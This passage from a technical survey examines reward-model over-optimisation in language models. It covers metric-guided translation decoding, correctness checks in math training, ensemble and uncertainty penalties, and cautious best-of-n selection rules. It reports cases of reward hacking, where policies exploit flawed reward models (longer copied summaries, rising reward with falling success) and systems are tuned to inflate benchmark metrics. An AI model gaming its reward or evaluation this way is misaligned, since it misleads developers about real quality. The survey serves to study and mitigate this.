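| Greedy | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 |
| Guided by COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 |
| Guided by BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 |

The metrics gave conflicting results here. Decoding with COMET raised COMET by more than a point but lowered BLEURT slightly and chrF by more than 3 points. Decoding with BLEURT lowered COMET. A test on Chinese-to-English translation showed the same pattern for language models used as judges. Decoding with Prometheus 2, an open model for judging text, raised its own average rating from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

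Decoding probably causes more interference because the metric picks the final text directly, whereas a filter affects it only through what the model learns. But the two experiments also used different translation models, and the small Gemma model had more room for real improvement, which may have made filtering look better.

Under COMET-guided decoding, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for about 63% of the translations. For about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average.

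### Evaluation with the selecting metric

In the earlier example with equally large, normally distributed true rewards and errors, the winner of 64 candidates has a score of 3.3 but a true reward of only 1.7. Evaluating it with a second metric removes the overestimate only if the two metrics' errors are unrelated:

| Correlation between the two metrics' errors | Average score from the second metric | True reward |
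|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Learned translation metrics often have similar architectures and training data, so we should expect their errors to be related. Pombal and colleagues found signs of this. Decoding with BLEURT also made COMET scores too high relative to chrF, though by less than decoding with COMET did.

The researchers also checked COMET against human ratings of English-to-Chinese translations from WMT24, the 2024 round of an annual translation competition. They compared GPT-4, which people had rated best, and Tower-v2-70B, which had used COMET to choose its translations, with four other systems that hadn't used COMET. COMET overrated Tower's translations relative to the human scores, the same kind of distortion as between COMET and chrF. GPT-4 and Tower are different models, so their styles may explain some of the difference. But the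 competition's overall results point the same way, because automatic metrics ranked the COMET-guided Tower system first in every language pair and people did not.

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which needs no human ratings:

1. Take translations from systems that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores. They used a random forest, which averages many decision trees.
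3. Score the COMET-guided system's translations with the other metrics.
4. Replace their actual COMET scores with the predicted ones.

If COMET gives a translation 90 but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 87 from COMET, MintAdjust assigns it about 87. The correction is incomplete because selecting by COMET also inflates scores on related metrics. It could also remove real improvements that only COMET detects.

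MintAdjust's gains over COMET were small. Pombal and colleagues measured how well each method's rankings of the Tower system against its rivals, and its confidence in those rankings, matched human ratings across 11 language pairs. Both methods scored 82.8% over all rivals. Over the strongest rivals, MintAdjust scored 68.5% and COMET 67.8%. Simply switching to xCOMET or MetricX did no better than keeping COMET. The best version of MintAdjust reached 86.6% over all rivals, but that figure is probably somewhat too high because it was the best of 18 combinations of training systems and input metrics tried on the same test.

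The organisers of the 2025 competition faced the same problem. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warn that some teams had optimised their systems for the metrics behind the ranking. The organisers included language-model judges partly to reduce this bias, then found that some teams had used one of these judges as a reward model. They planned to replace the automatic ranking with human ratings, but could afford to have only about 18 systems per language pair rated and used automatic scores to choose them. A system with inflated scores could therefore displace a better one from the human evaluation.

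Google used the translation metric MetricX at several stages of developing TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models. According to *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), the developers used it to choose which source texts to translate and to pick the best of 128 translations of each. It was also one of five rewards in reinforcement learning. The developers then evaluated the models with MetricX, and error scores fell in all 55 language pairs they tested.

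Professional translators also compared the largest model with the version of Gemma it came from. They found fewer or less serious errors in seven of ten language pairs, so most of the improvement was real. They found no improvement in the two pairs that translate into German, although MetricX's error score for English to German had fallen from 1.63 to 1.19 on a different test set. They rated the new model worse from Japanese to English, with an error score of 13.4 instead of 11.6, because it mistranslated more names. The developers didn't test how much each use of MetricX contributed to these results.

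### Correctness checks during training

Mathematics lets developers reuse a reward model more safely, because they can check final answers during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe a reward model that Alibaba's Qwen team used at three stages:

- **Data selection.** For problems with known answers, the team kept only solutions with the right answer, then chose those with the highest reward scores. For synthetic problems without known answers, they used a weighted majority vote to decide which answer was probably right.
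- **Reinforcement learning.** They combined the reward model's score with a check of the final answer.
- **Re-ranking.** They sampled eight solutions and returned the one with the highest reward score, with no check of the answer.

If $r_m$ is the reward model's score and $r_v$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward in the second stage is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (r_v - 1).$$

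The first term is always between 0 and 1, so a correct answer gets a positive reward and a wrong answer gets a negative one, however much the reward model overrates it. The reward model affects only the ranking among correct solutions and among wrong ones.

This should keep the reward model's overrating of wrong answers from compounding across stages. If a wrong answer never earns more reward than a correct one, training is unlikely to make the policy produce more of the wrong answers that the reward model overrates, so re-ranking is closer to a single round of selection. The protection is weaker for synthetic problems, where the majority answer may be wrong. It also doesn't cover solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which all three stages will favour if the reward model overrates them.

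The next table gives average accuracy on seven English-language benchmarks, without the help of a Python interpreter:

| Policy size | One solution | Majority vote of 8 | Highest reward score of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 56.9% | 60.6% | 64.5% |
| 7 billion | 62.9% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| 72 billion | 68.2% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

Re-ranking still helped, and did better than majority voting, after the same reward model had been used in training. But Yang and colleagues didn't report re-ranking results for a policy trained without the reward model, so their table can't show whether reuse reduced the benefit.

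The reward model's advantage over majority voting shrank from 3.9 points for the smallest policy to 0.6 for the largest, perhaps because a stronger policy's mistakes are fewer and harder to detect. On MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, the largest policy scored 80.8% with one solution, 84.9% with majority voting and 80.1% with the reward model. When the same policy could use a Python interpreter, it scored 85.0% with majority voting and 90.0% with the reward model.

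## Estimating uncertainty and penalising doubtful scores

When no checker can catch a wrong answer, a developer can try to estimate how far to trust each score. Lowering a score in proportion to its uncertainty is called pessimism. If $u(x,y)$ measures the uncertainty about a response, re-ranking returns the response with the highest value of

$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,u(x,y),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This helps only if $u$ is high for the responses that the reward model overrates.

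### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues, who measured how translation reduces a reward model's accuracy, also tried to detect the translated text. They adapted the energy score, a method from classification. For a prompt with two responses that score $r_0$ and $r_1$, the energy is

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r_0} + e^{r_1}\right).$$

Low energy is supposed to mean that the pair resembles the training data. In a classifier, the output for each class rises as an input looks more like that class's training examples, so if every output is low, the input resembles none of the training examples. The method needs only the scores, so it works even if the reward model's internals and training data are secret.

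Two measures describe how well energy separates shifted pairs from familiar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random shifted pair has a higher energy than a random familiar pair, so guessing gives 50%. Researchers usually define the false-positive rate at 95% as the share of shifted pairs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets through 95% of familiar pairs.

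| Translated part | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Prompt | 63.1% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

At that threshold, the energy score would detect only 28.5% of the pairs with translated responses. In a batch of 900 familiar pairs and 100 translated ones, it would flag about 45 familiar pairs and 29 translated ones. Detection improved when LeVine and colleagues scrambled more of the words. The score therefore works worst on mild shifts, where the reward model was most overconfident.

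The method has a more basic problem with overrated responses. Suppose an ordinary pair scores 1 and 0.5, which gives an energy of −1.5. If the reward model overrates the first response and scores it 5 instead, the energy falls to −5.0, so the pair looks more familiar than before. For a single response, the formula reduces to $S = -r$, and the penalised score is

$$r - \lambda S = (1+\lambda)\,r.$$

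Best-of-n would therefore return the same response with or without the penalty. A filter that dropped high-energy responses would be applying a minimum reward. The energy also depends on the arbitrary constant that a Bradley-Terry model can add to all its scores for a prompt.

The method probably detected translated and scrambled text because the reward model tended to give it low scores. Selection already discards low-scoring responses, so detecting them helps little against over-optimisation.

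The energy score could still be useful for monitoring a whole batch. If energies are roughly normally distributed, an AUROC of 72.8% means the averages for shifted and familiar pairs differ by about 0.86 standard deviations. That is too little to classify one pair reliably, but averaging over 100 pairs would make the difference obvious. However, a shift that raised the scores would look like an improvement.

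### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same response. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so their disagreement can measure uncertainty. Training several full models takes a lot of compute, and *RewardUQ* describes ensembles that need less because their members share one language model and differ only in small added components.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models:

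- **Mean:** $\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i$
- **Minimum:** $\min_i r_i$
- **Variance penalty:** $\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$

The next table applies them to three made-up responses, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, scored correctly | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| B, overrated by one model | 4.5, 1.8, 1.5, 1.7, 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
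| C, overrated by all five | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Given only A and B, the mean selects B, the overrated response, while the other two rules select A. If C is also a candidate, all three rules select C.

Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward, and each ensemble had five much smaller reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. With up to 12,500 candidates, selecting by the ensemble's minimum score or with a variance penalty led to no over-optimisation. Selecting by the mean score also avoided over-optimisation when the training labels were clean, but not when the researchers reversed 25% of them. With 44-million-parameter members, ensembles improved the final true reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up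 to 75% with noisy ones. Four or five members gave most of the benefit.

These are impressive results, but, like Gao and colleagues' experiments, they can't reveal errors that the large reward model shares with the small ones.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to be comparable. If one member adds −10 to every score for a prompt, its score is always the minimum, and the ensemble behaves like that one model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such constants make the minimum and median meaningless unless training fixes them. Differences between the constants also distort the variance, but they don't change how the mean ranks responses to the same prompt. When re-ranking, a developer could remove most of the problem by subtracting each member's average score over the candidates from its scores.

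Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller benefits using human preference data. They re-ranked up to 64 summaries with ensembles of five 3-billion-parameter models, then used a larger reward model to compare the winners with unselected summaries. A single reward model's picks won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. When the comparisons were repeated with a language model not trained on that data, the separately pretrained ensemble again did better on summaries, but the two ensembles did not differ significantly on dialogue.

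Taking the mean was usually among the best ways to combine the scores here, and taking the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This may be because a response that one ensemble member badly overrates is much less likely to appear among 64 candidates than among 12,500.

### Errors that all members share

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show mathematically why ensembles miss errors like the one in response C. Suppose each of $J$ reward models makes an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and the $u_j$ are independent, with equal variances. The variance of the ensemble's average error is then

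$$\text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J},$$

while the expected disagreement between members is

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

The shared error $c$ does not appear in the second formula. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

If the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$, the ensemble is worth only $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent reward models. Afrin and Shihab also bound how much the ensemble's average score can overstate the winner's quality in best-of-n. For errors with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement is at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here $v$ equals the variance of the average error if the errors are normal. With $\rho = 0.5$, a standard deviation of 1 for each member's error and 64 candidates, the results are as follows:

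| Members | Equivalent independent models | Limit on expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Five members provide most of the possible reduction, and no number of similar models removes the rest.

Changing the formula for combining the scores wouldn't reveal an error that all the reward models share. If five models all give a response a score of 3, its true reward may be 3, or it may be 1 and all five may overrate it by 2. The scores are identical in both cases, and Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting a shared error requires outside information or further assumptions. A stronger judge could provide that information, but its random mistakes would look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. They therefore recommend two outside checks with unrelated errors, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge.

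*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy for the true reward if the models' errors average out, or the policy for a biased reward if the models share a bias.

Experiments with reinforcement learning show such errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarisation policy against an ensemble, its summaries became twice as long and copied much more from the original posts. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer chances for error. In dialogue, the policy trained against the ensemble produced as many lists as policies trained against several of its individual members. The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses near the boundary between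 good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, encountered the same problem with a language model that plays a text-based game about household tasks. After the first 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's success rate fell from 82% to 70% while the process reward kept rising. Choudhury then trained several reward models on different parts of the data to try to detect the over-optimisation without measuring success directly. This did not work, because all of their scores rose during training.

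Even reward models from different developers can fail together. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics improved at first, then declined while the average judgement kept rising. This experiment didn't penalise disagreement, so a more cautious way of combining the judgements might have done better.

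The choice of base model can also matter more than the method of estimating uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compared ensembles with Bayesian methods, which infer a range of plausible parameters for one reward model, and found that model size and initialisation had the largest effects. It recommends starting from a model already tuned for reward modelling. This may improve the estimates on familiar data, but every ensemble member would then inherit that model's errors.

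### Uncertainty about the reward model and the policy

A process reward model (PRM) can also be wrong because its training labels came from a stronger or weaker policy than the one it now scores. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate this mismatch from the PRM's own mistakes. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the policy behind the training labels completes a partial solution correctly, and $q_2$ the same chance for the policy now in use. If the PRM predicts $r$, its error is

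$$r - q_2 = (r - q_1) + (q_1 - q_2).$$

Suppose a strong model provided the labels and succeeds from a certain step 75% of the time, while the weaker policy in use succeeds 6% of the time. If the PRM predicts 80%, it overrates the step by 74 points for the weaker policy. Of these, 5 points come from the PRM's error in predicting the strong model's success, and 69 come from the difference between the two policies.

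Qiao and colleagues' method, BayesianPRM, uses an ensemble of scoring layers on one shared language model and adjusts their weights in two steps:

1. A small network, trained on held-out data, estimates which layers are most reliable for the partial solution and gives them more weight.
2. The method multiplies each layer's weight by $e^{-r_m/\beta}$, where $r_m$ is that layer's prediction, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This favours lower predictions, and a smaller $\beta$ makes the effect stronger.

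If three layers predict 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first step gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their weighted average is 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second step lowers it to 0.57.

The second step uses no information about the policy in use, although it is meant to correct for the mismatch between policies. For small adjustments, it lowers the score by roughly the weighted variance of the predictions divided by $\beta$, so it is another penalty on disagreement. If all the layers learned from the strong model and predict 0.8, the score stays at 0.8, however weak the new policy is. When the new policy is stronger than the one used to produce the labels, the PRM may already underrate its steps, and the second step would lower their scores further.

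The method nevertheless improved results on questions about images. The table shows average accuracy over four benchmarks, with 16 candidates from InternVL3-8B, an open model that accepts images and text:

| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One response, no selection | 51.8% |
| Majority vote | 54.3% |
| Standard PRM | 55.0% |
| BayesianPRM without the first step | 55.9% |
| BayesianPRM without the second step | 55.7% |
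| BayesianPRM | 56.5% |

Removing either step lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, though by less than a point on average. The standard deviation between training runs was 0.5 to 1.1 points on each benchmark, so the contribution of each step is uncertain. Calibration improved more clearly, and the average calibration error fell from 25.7% for the standard PRM to 18.6%. Sixteen candidates are too few to show whether the method would prevent a decline at larger $n$.

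### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, propose a method that needs only one reward model. It reverses a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where a predictor makes large errors, since these are likely to be new. Caution instead penalises responses on which the predictor makes large errors. It works as follows:

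1. Run a response through the first 10 layers of the reward model and record the resulting internal representation, $T(x,y)$. The reward model itself never changes.
2. Train a second, lighter network, $P_\theta$, to predict this representation on ordinary responses from the policy. This requires no labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the prediction error $\alpha(x,y) = \lVert P_\theta(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$.
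4. Return the candidate with the highest value of $\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$.

The predictor should do well on responses like those in its training data and worse on others. Scoring a candidate takes two more passes through networks that each use about as much compute as the reward model, and all the passes can run in parallel.

Yu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the DeBERTa reward model from OpenAssistant, the one that LeVine and colleagues had studied. They trained the predictor on up to 5,000 of the policy's responses to school mathematics problems from the GSM8K training set. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates, with the highest accuracy at any number of candidates in brackets:

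| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty only | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Reward and penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at 512 candidates by almost 10 points, leaving it only slightly below its peak. These runs weighted the penalty much more heavily than the reward. Yu and colleagues put both on a common scale and varied $\lambda$ from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), so they apparently also multiplied the reward by $1-\lambda$. Their appendix gives the main setting as both 0.2 and 0.8, but only 0.8 fits the results. In a separate test on GSM8K, accuracy at 512 candidates was 72.5% with $\lambda = 0.2$ and 81.0% with $\lambda = 0.8$.

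Accuracy depended heavily on the predictor's target. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model's representation, accuracy at 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9%. Lower training error didn't help. The predictors with the lowest error, 0.127, reached 78.4% and 80.2%, while simpler ones with errors of 0.242 to 0.281 reached 81.3% to 82.2%. A predictor that is too capable may also predict the representations of unusual responses, so they no longer stand out.

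### What the predictor treats as typical

The predictor learns what is typical of the policy's responses, which Yu and colleagues use as a convenient substitute for the reward model's training data. The two can differ considerably under generator shift. Suppose a new policy often claims to have checked its answers, and the reward model, which was never trained on such claims, overrates them. Caution does not penalise the claims, because they are common in the predictor's training data. It would penalise a concise style that is rare for this policy but was common in the reward model's training data, even though the reward model scores that style accurately.

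Caution therefore mainly addresses selection shift. Yu and colleagues' mathematical analysis treats responses as vectors. It assumes that the learned reward is correct in certain directions and can be wrong only in the others, and that the predictor learns only the directions where the reward is correct. Under these and further simplifying assumptions, caution provably does better than ordinary best-of-n. The experimental conditions were less favourable, because the predictor learned from samples that could already contain the features the reward model misjudges.

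A developer with access to the reward model's training responses could train the predictor on them instead, which would address generator shift more directly. But if every response from a new policy is about equally unfamiliar, the penalty will be similar for all of them and will hardly affect re-ranking. The developer might still be able to use the penalty as a sign that the reward model needs checking.

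### When the penalty works better alone

On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone beat the penalty and reward combined. On BigBench-Hard, adding the reward halved accuracy at 512 candidates, from 22.1% to 11.0%. Even on GSM8K, adding the reward raised accuracy by less than a percentage point. So most of the benefit of caution in these experiments came from relying less on a poor reward model.

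Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model fails on problems much harder than those it was trained on, and then favours responses that only look good. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a predictor trained only on school mathematics should help with BigBench-Hard. The predictor was not trained on the policy's answers to BigBench-Hard tasks, so a low prediction error cannot mean that a response resembles the policy's usual answers to them.

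Formatting may explain part of the result. The prompt required the final answer in a particular format, and Yu and colleagues note that many GSM8K responses contained the right answer but not in that format. In one of their examples, a long, wrong solution lacked the required ending, yet the reward model ranked it first out of 1,000. Caution moved it down to 996th and, in another example, moved a short, correct and properly formatted solution up from 976th to first. Comparing caution with a simple format check would show how much of the gain came from detecting doubtful rewards.

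The reward model was also old. Yu and colleagues chose it because it outperformed two newer Skywork models with about a billion parameters or fewer, but they did not test the larger reward models that lead current benchmarks. With a better reward model, a penalty weight of 0.8 could discard useful information. A developer should therefore test the reward alone, the penalty alone and a majority vote before adopting a combination.

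### Filtering out doubtful responses

Filters can also use all three kinds of signal, though not equally well. The energy score is best for checking whether a new batch differs from earlier ones. With an ensemble, one option is to keep only responses whose mean score, minus a multiple of the standard deviation across members, exceeds a threshold. This rule again compares scores across prompts, so it works better with reward models that predict the probability of a correct answer than with Bradley-Terry models.

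To guard against unreliable scores, the filter can subtract the estimated prediction error from each score or drop the responses with the largest estimated errors. A single error cutoff for all prompts would tend to remove every response to unfamiliar prompts, including good ones. Comparing errors only among responses to the same prompt avoids this.

Even then, the filter will lose some good responses because they are unusual. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 300 are correct and 700 wrong, and a tenth of each group is unusual. The reward model passes 80% of correct responses and 10% of ordinary wrong ones, but it overrates all 70 unusual wrong ones. The developer then adds a penalty that removes 90% of the unusual responses that would otherwise pass:

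| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct responses kept | 216 | 216 |
| Unusual correct responses kept | 24 | 2 |
| Wrong responses kept | 133 | 70 |
| Share of kept data that is correct | 64% | 76% |

Filtering makes the data more accurate but removes over 90% of the unusual correct solutions. If the next policy exactly reproduced the kept data, such solutions would make up about 0.8% of its responses, down from 3%. A predictor retrained on that policy's responses would rate them as even more unusual, so repeated filtering could eliminate them.

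Penalising uncertain scores may lose the most on hard prompts. If a policy solves a problem once in 50 attempts, the correct solution may well look different from the other 49, and the policy could also learn the most from it. Dropping it could remove a rare method from the policy's training and reduce coverage.

Members of a reward-model ensemble may disagree most about difficult or subjective prompts, so strictly penalising disagreement would leave mainly easy ones. Developers can limit this loss by checking uncertain responses by other means and discarding only those that fail.

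## Selection rules that rely less on the top score

A developer can also leave the scores alone and change how selection uses them. The simplest change is to sample fewer candidates. Other rules sample many candidates but sometimes return one that didn't get the top score.

### Choosing n with true labels

The reward model's scores can't show which $n$ is best, because the winner's score rises with $n$ whether or not its true reward does. A developer needs true labels, such as checked answers or human ratings, for prompts not used in training. The direct approach is to run best-of-n on these prompts with several values of $n$ and label the winners. With 1,000 winners marked right or wrong, the measured accuracy has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however large $n$ is.

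Many developers instead have labels for ordinary responses, for example because users rated one answer to each question. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how to use these labels by sampling more responses to each labelled response's prompt and scoring them all. The labelled response's rank then gives the multiplier $nF^{n-1}$ derived earlier, which is how many times as often best-of-n would return that response as the policy would write it.

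Their full estimator adds a model that predicts the true reward. For $K$ prompts, the estimated true reward of best-of-n is

$$\hat V_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\hat v_i + w_i\,(y_i - \hat y_i)\Big],$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the predicted true reward of the winner for prompt $i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the actual and predicted labels of the one labelled response, and $w_i$ is its multiplier. The second part corrects the predictor's errors on average, so a poor predictor doesn't bias the result. In tests on GSM8K with 256 candidates, predictions without this correction were off by 1 to 10 points.

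The estimates are imprecise when $n$ is large, because nearly all the weight falls on the few labelled responses that scored near the top. At $n = 256$, the 3,973 labels gave only about as much precision as 25 equally weighted ones, and the estimates were typically off by 4 to 10 points. A developer who can still choose what to label would get much better estimates by labelling winners.

Schweisthal and colleagues compared two ways to pick $n$ from these estimates. One takes the $n$ with the highest estimated true reward. The other takes the $n$ with the highest lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single response, and falls back to a single response if no bound is above zero. The table shows the change in GSM8K accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a single response:

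| Reward model | Policy | Best-of-256 | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | Gemma-2-2B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| OpenAssistant | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| OpenAssistant | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | Gemma-2-2B | 23.7 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 15.9 | 15.1 | 14.1 |
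| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

For Qwen with the OpenAssistant reward model, a single response was best, so any selection did harm. Choosing the $n$ with the highest estimate did harm in 73% of repetitions, while choosing by the lower bound did harm in 14%. In theory, the lower bound should do harm at most 5% of the time given enough data, but the confidence intervals were too narrow at the largest values of $n$. When $n$ could go up to 512, the 14% rose to 33%. A developer should therefore leave out values of $n$ that have too few labels for a reliable estimate. With the better Skywork reward model, the lower bound never did harm, but it scored 1 to 3 points lower than best-of-256.

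### Soft best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n samples $n$ responses and picks one at random, giving response $i$ the probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, soft best-of-n gives every candidate the same chance, and with a very large $\lambda$ it becomes ordinary best-of-n. For example, if five responses, A to E, score 1.0, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, soft best-of-n with $\lambda = 5$ returns A 61% of the time, B 22% and C 14%. With $\lambda = 20$, it returns A 98% of the time.

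*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* recommends soft best-of-n in case a response like A is overrated. If $\lambda$ stays fixed, adding candidates eventually stops making selection stricter, so true reward levels off. The drawback is that the developer has to choose both $n$ and $\lambda$.

The same researchers propose Best-of-Poisson, whose only setting is $\mu$. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, samples one more response than that number, and returns the highest-scoring response. It uses $\mu + 1$ candidates on average, and $\mu$ need not be a whole number, so a developer can adjust the strength of selection smoothly. If we measure scores as percentiles, its KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

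However, Best-of-Poisson still returns the top-scoring response from each sample. In the reported experiments, its true reward rose and fell much as it did with best-of-n. It therefore offers finer control over selection but no extra protection against that fall.

### HedgeTune

HedgeTune, from the same paper, looks for the setting at which true reward stops rising. It needs both a score and a true reward for many sampled responses. After converting the scores to percentiles $u$, it looks for the $n$ that solves

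$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$. The left-hand side is the slope of the best-of-n curve. For soft best-of-n, HedgeTune raises $\lambda$ as long as the higher-scoring responses among those the rule tends to return are truly better.

In the paper's toy example, true reward is highest at the 92nd percentile of scores and falls to zero at the very top. Average true reward rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12 or 13, then falls to 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune correctly finds the peak.

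The slope is also zero at the bottom of a dip. In some of the paper's experiments, true reward fell at first and rose later, and solving the equation in those cases could give the worst setting instead of the best. A developer who has the labels can avoid this by calculating the whole curve. The researchers also found soft best-of-n harder to tune, because their proof that the curve turns at most once doesn't cover that method and simple estimates were numerically unstable.

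Two experiments tested tuning. One used 60,000 sampled summaries of a single Reddit post, with the scores of the best ones reversed. True reward was the chance of beating a random summary by a set margin. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ raised true reward by about 10% over best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates.

The other experiment repeated Coste and colleagues' set-up, in which a larger reward model provides the true reward and the reward models being tested have 44 million parameters. Well-tuned soft best-of-n reached about the same peak true reward as best-of-n, then stayed nearly level as the number of candidates grew. With some reward models, selection lowered the true reward from the start, and the best $\lambda$ was zero.

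This set-up had 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million true rewards. A larger model can supply these rewards, but people could not label that many responses. If the larger model shares the smaller one's errors, tuning would favour settings that exploit those errors.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed a rule called InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how much more common selection can make any response. A setting $\beta$ controls how cautious it is. With scores between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

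1. **Normalising constant.** Sample $N$ responses and find a cutoff $c$ such that the weights in the next step average 1.
2. **Clipped linear weights.** Give each response the weight $w = \max\big(0, (r - c)/\beta\big)$. Responses that score below the cutoff get no weight.
3. **Rejection sampling.** Go through freshly sampled responses one at a time and accept each with probability $w/M$, where $M = (1-c)/\beta$ is the largest possible weight. Return the first response accepted. If none of $N$ responses passes, return one more sample without checking it.

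For responses A to E with $\beta = 0.2$, the weights must add up to 5, so the scores above the cutoff must exceed it by a total of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. A cutoff of 0.5 achieves this, because $0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1$. The largest weight is then $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. If the policy writes the five responses equally often, the results are:

| Response | Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance when sampled | Share of returned responses |
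|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.5 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 0.8 | 1.5 | 60% | 30% |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 | 40% | 20% |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| E | 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The rule accepts 40% of samples, so getting one accepted sample takes 2.5 draws on average. A smaller $\beta$ makes the rule greedier. With $\beta = 0.05$, the cutoff rises to 0.775 and A's share rises to 90%.

Sampling more candidates improves the estimate of the cutoff and makes an acceptance more likely, but it doesn't raise the limit $M$. This is why the guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows. Consider again the reward model that overrates one worthless response in 1,000, for which best-of-4,096 had an average true reward of only 0.02. With that many candidates or more, InferenceTimePessimism gives roughly:

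| $\beta$ | Largest multiplier | Chance of a worthless response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.85 |
| 0.005 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.95 |
| 0.0001 | 132 | 13% | 0.86 |

The rule is too cautious in the first row and too greedy in the last, so $\beta$ still needs tuning. Huang and colleagues' bound on regret contains the same trade-off:

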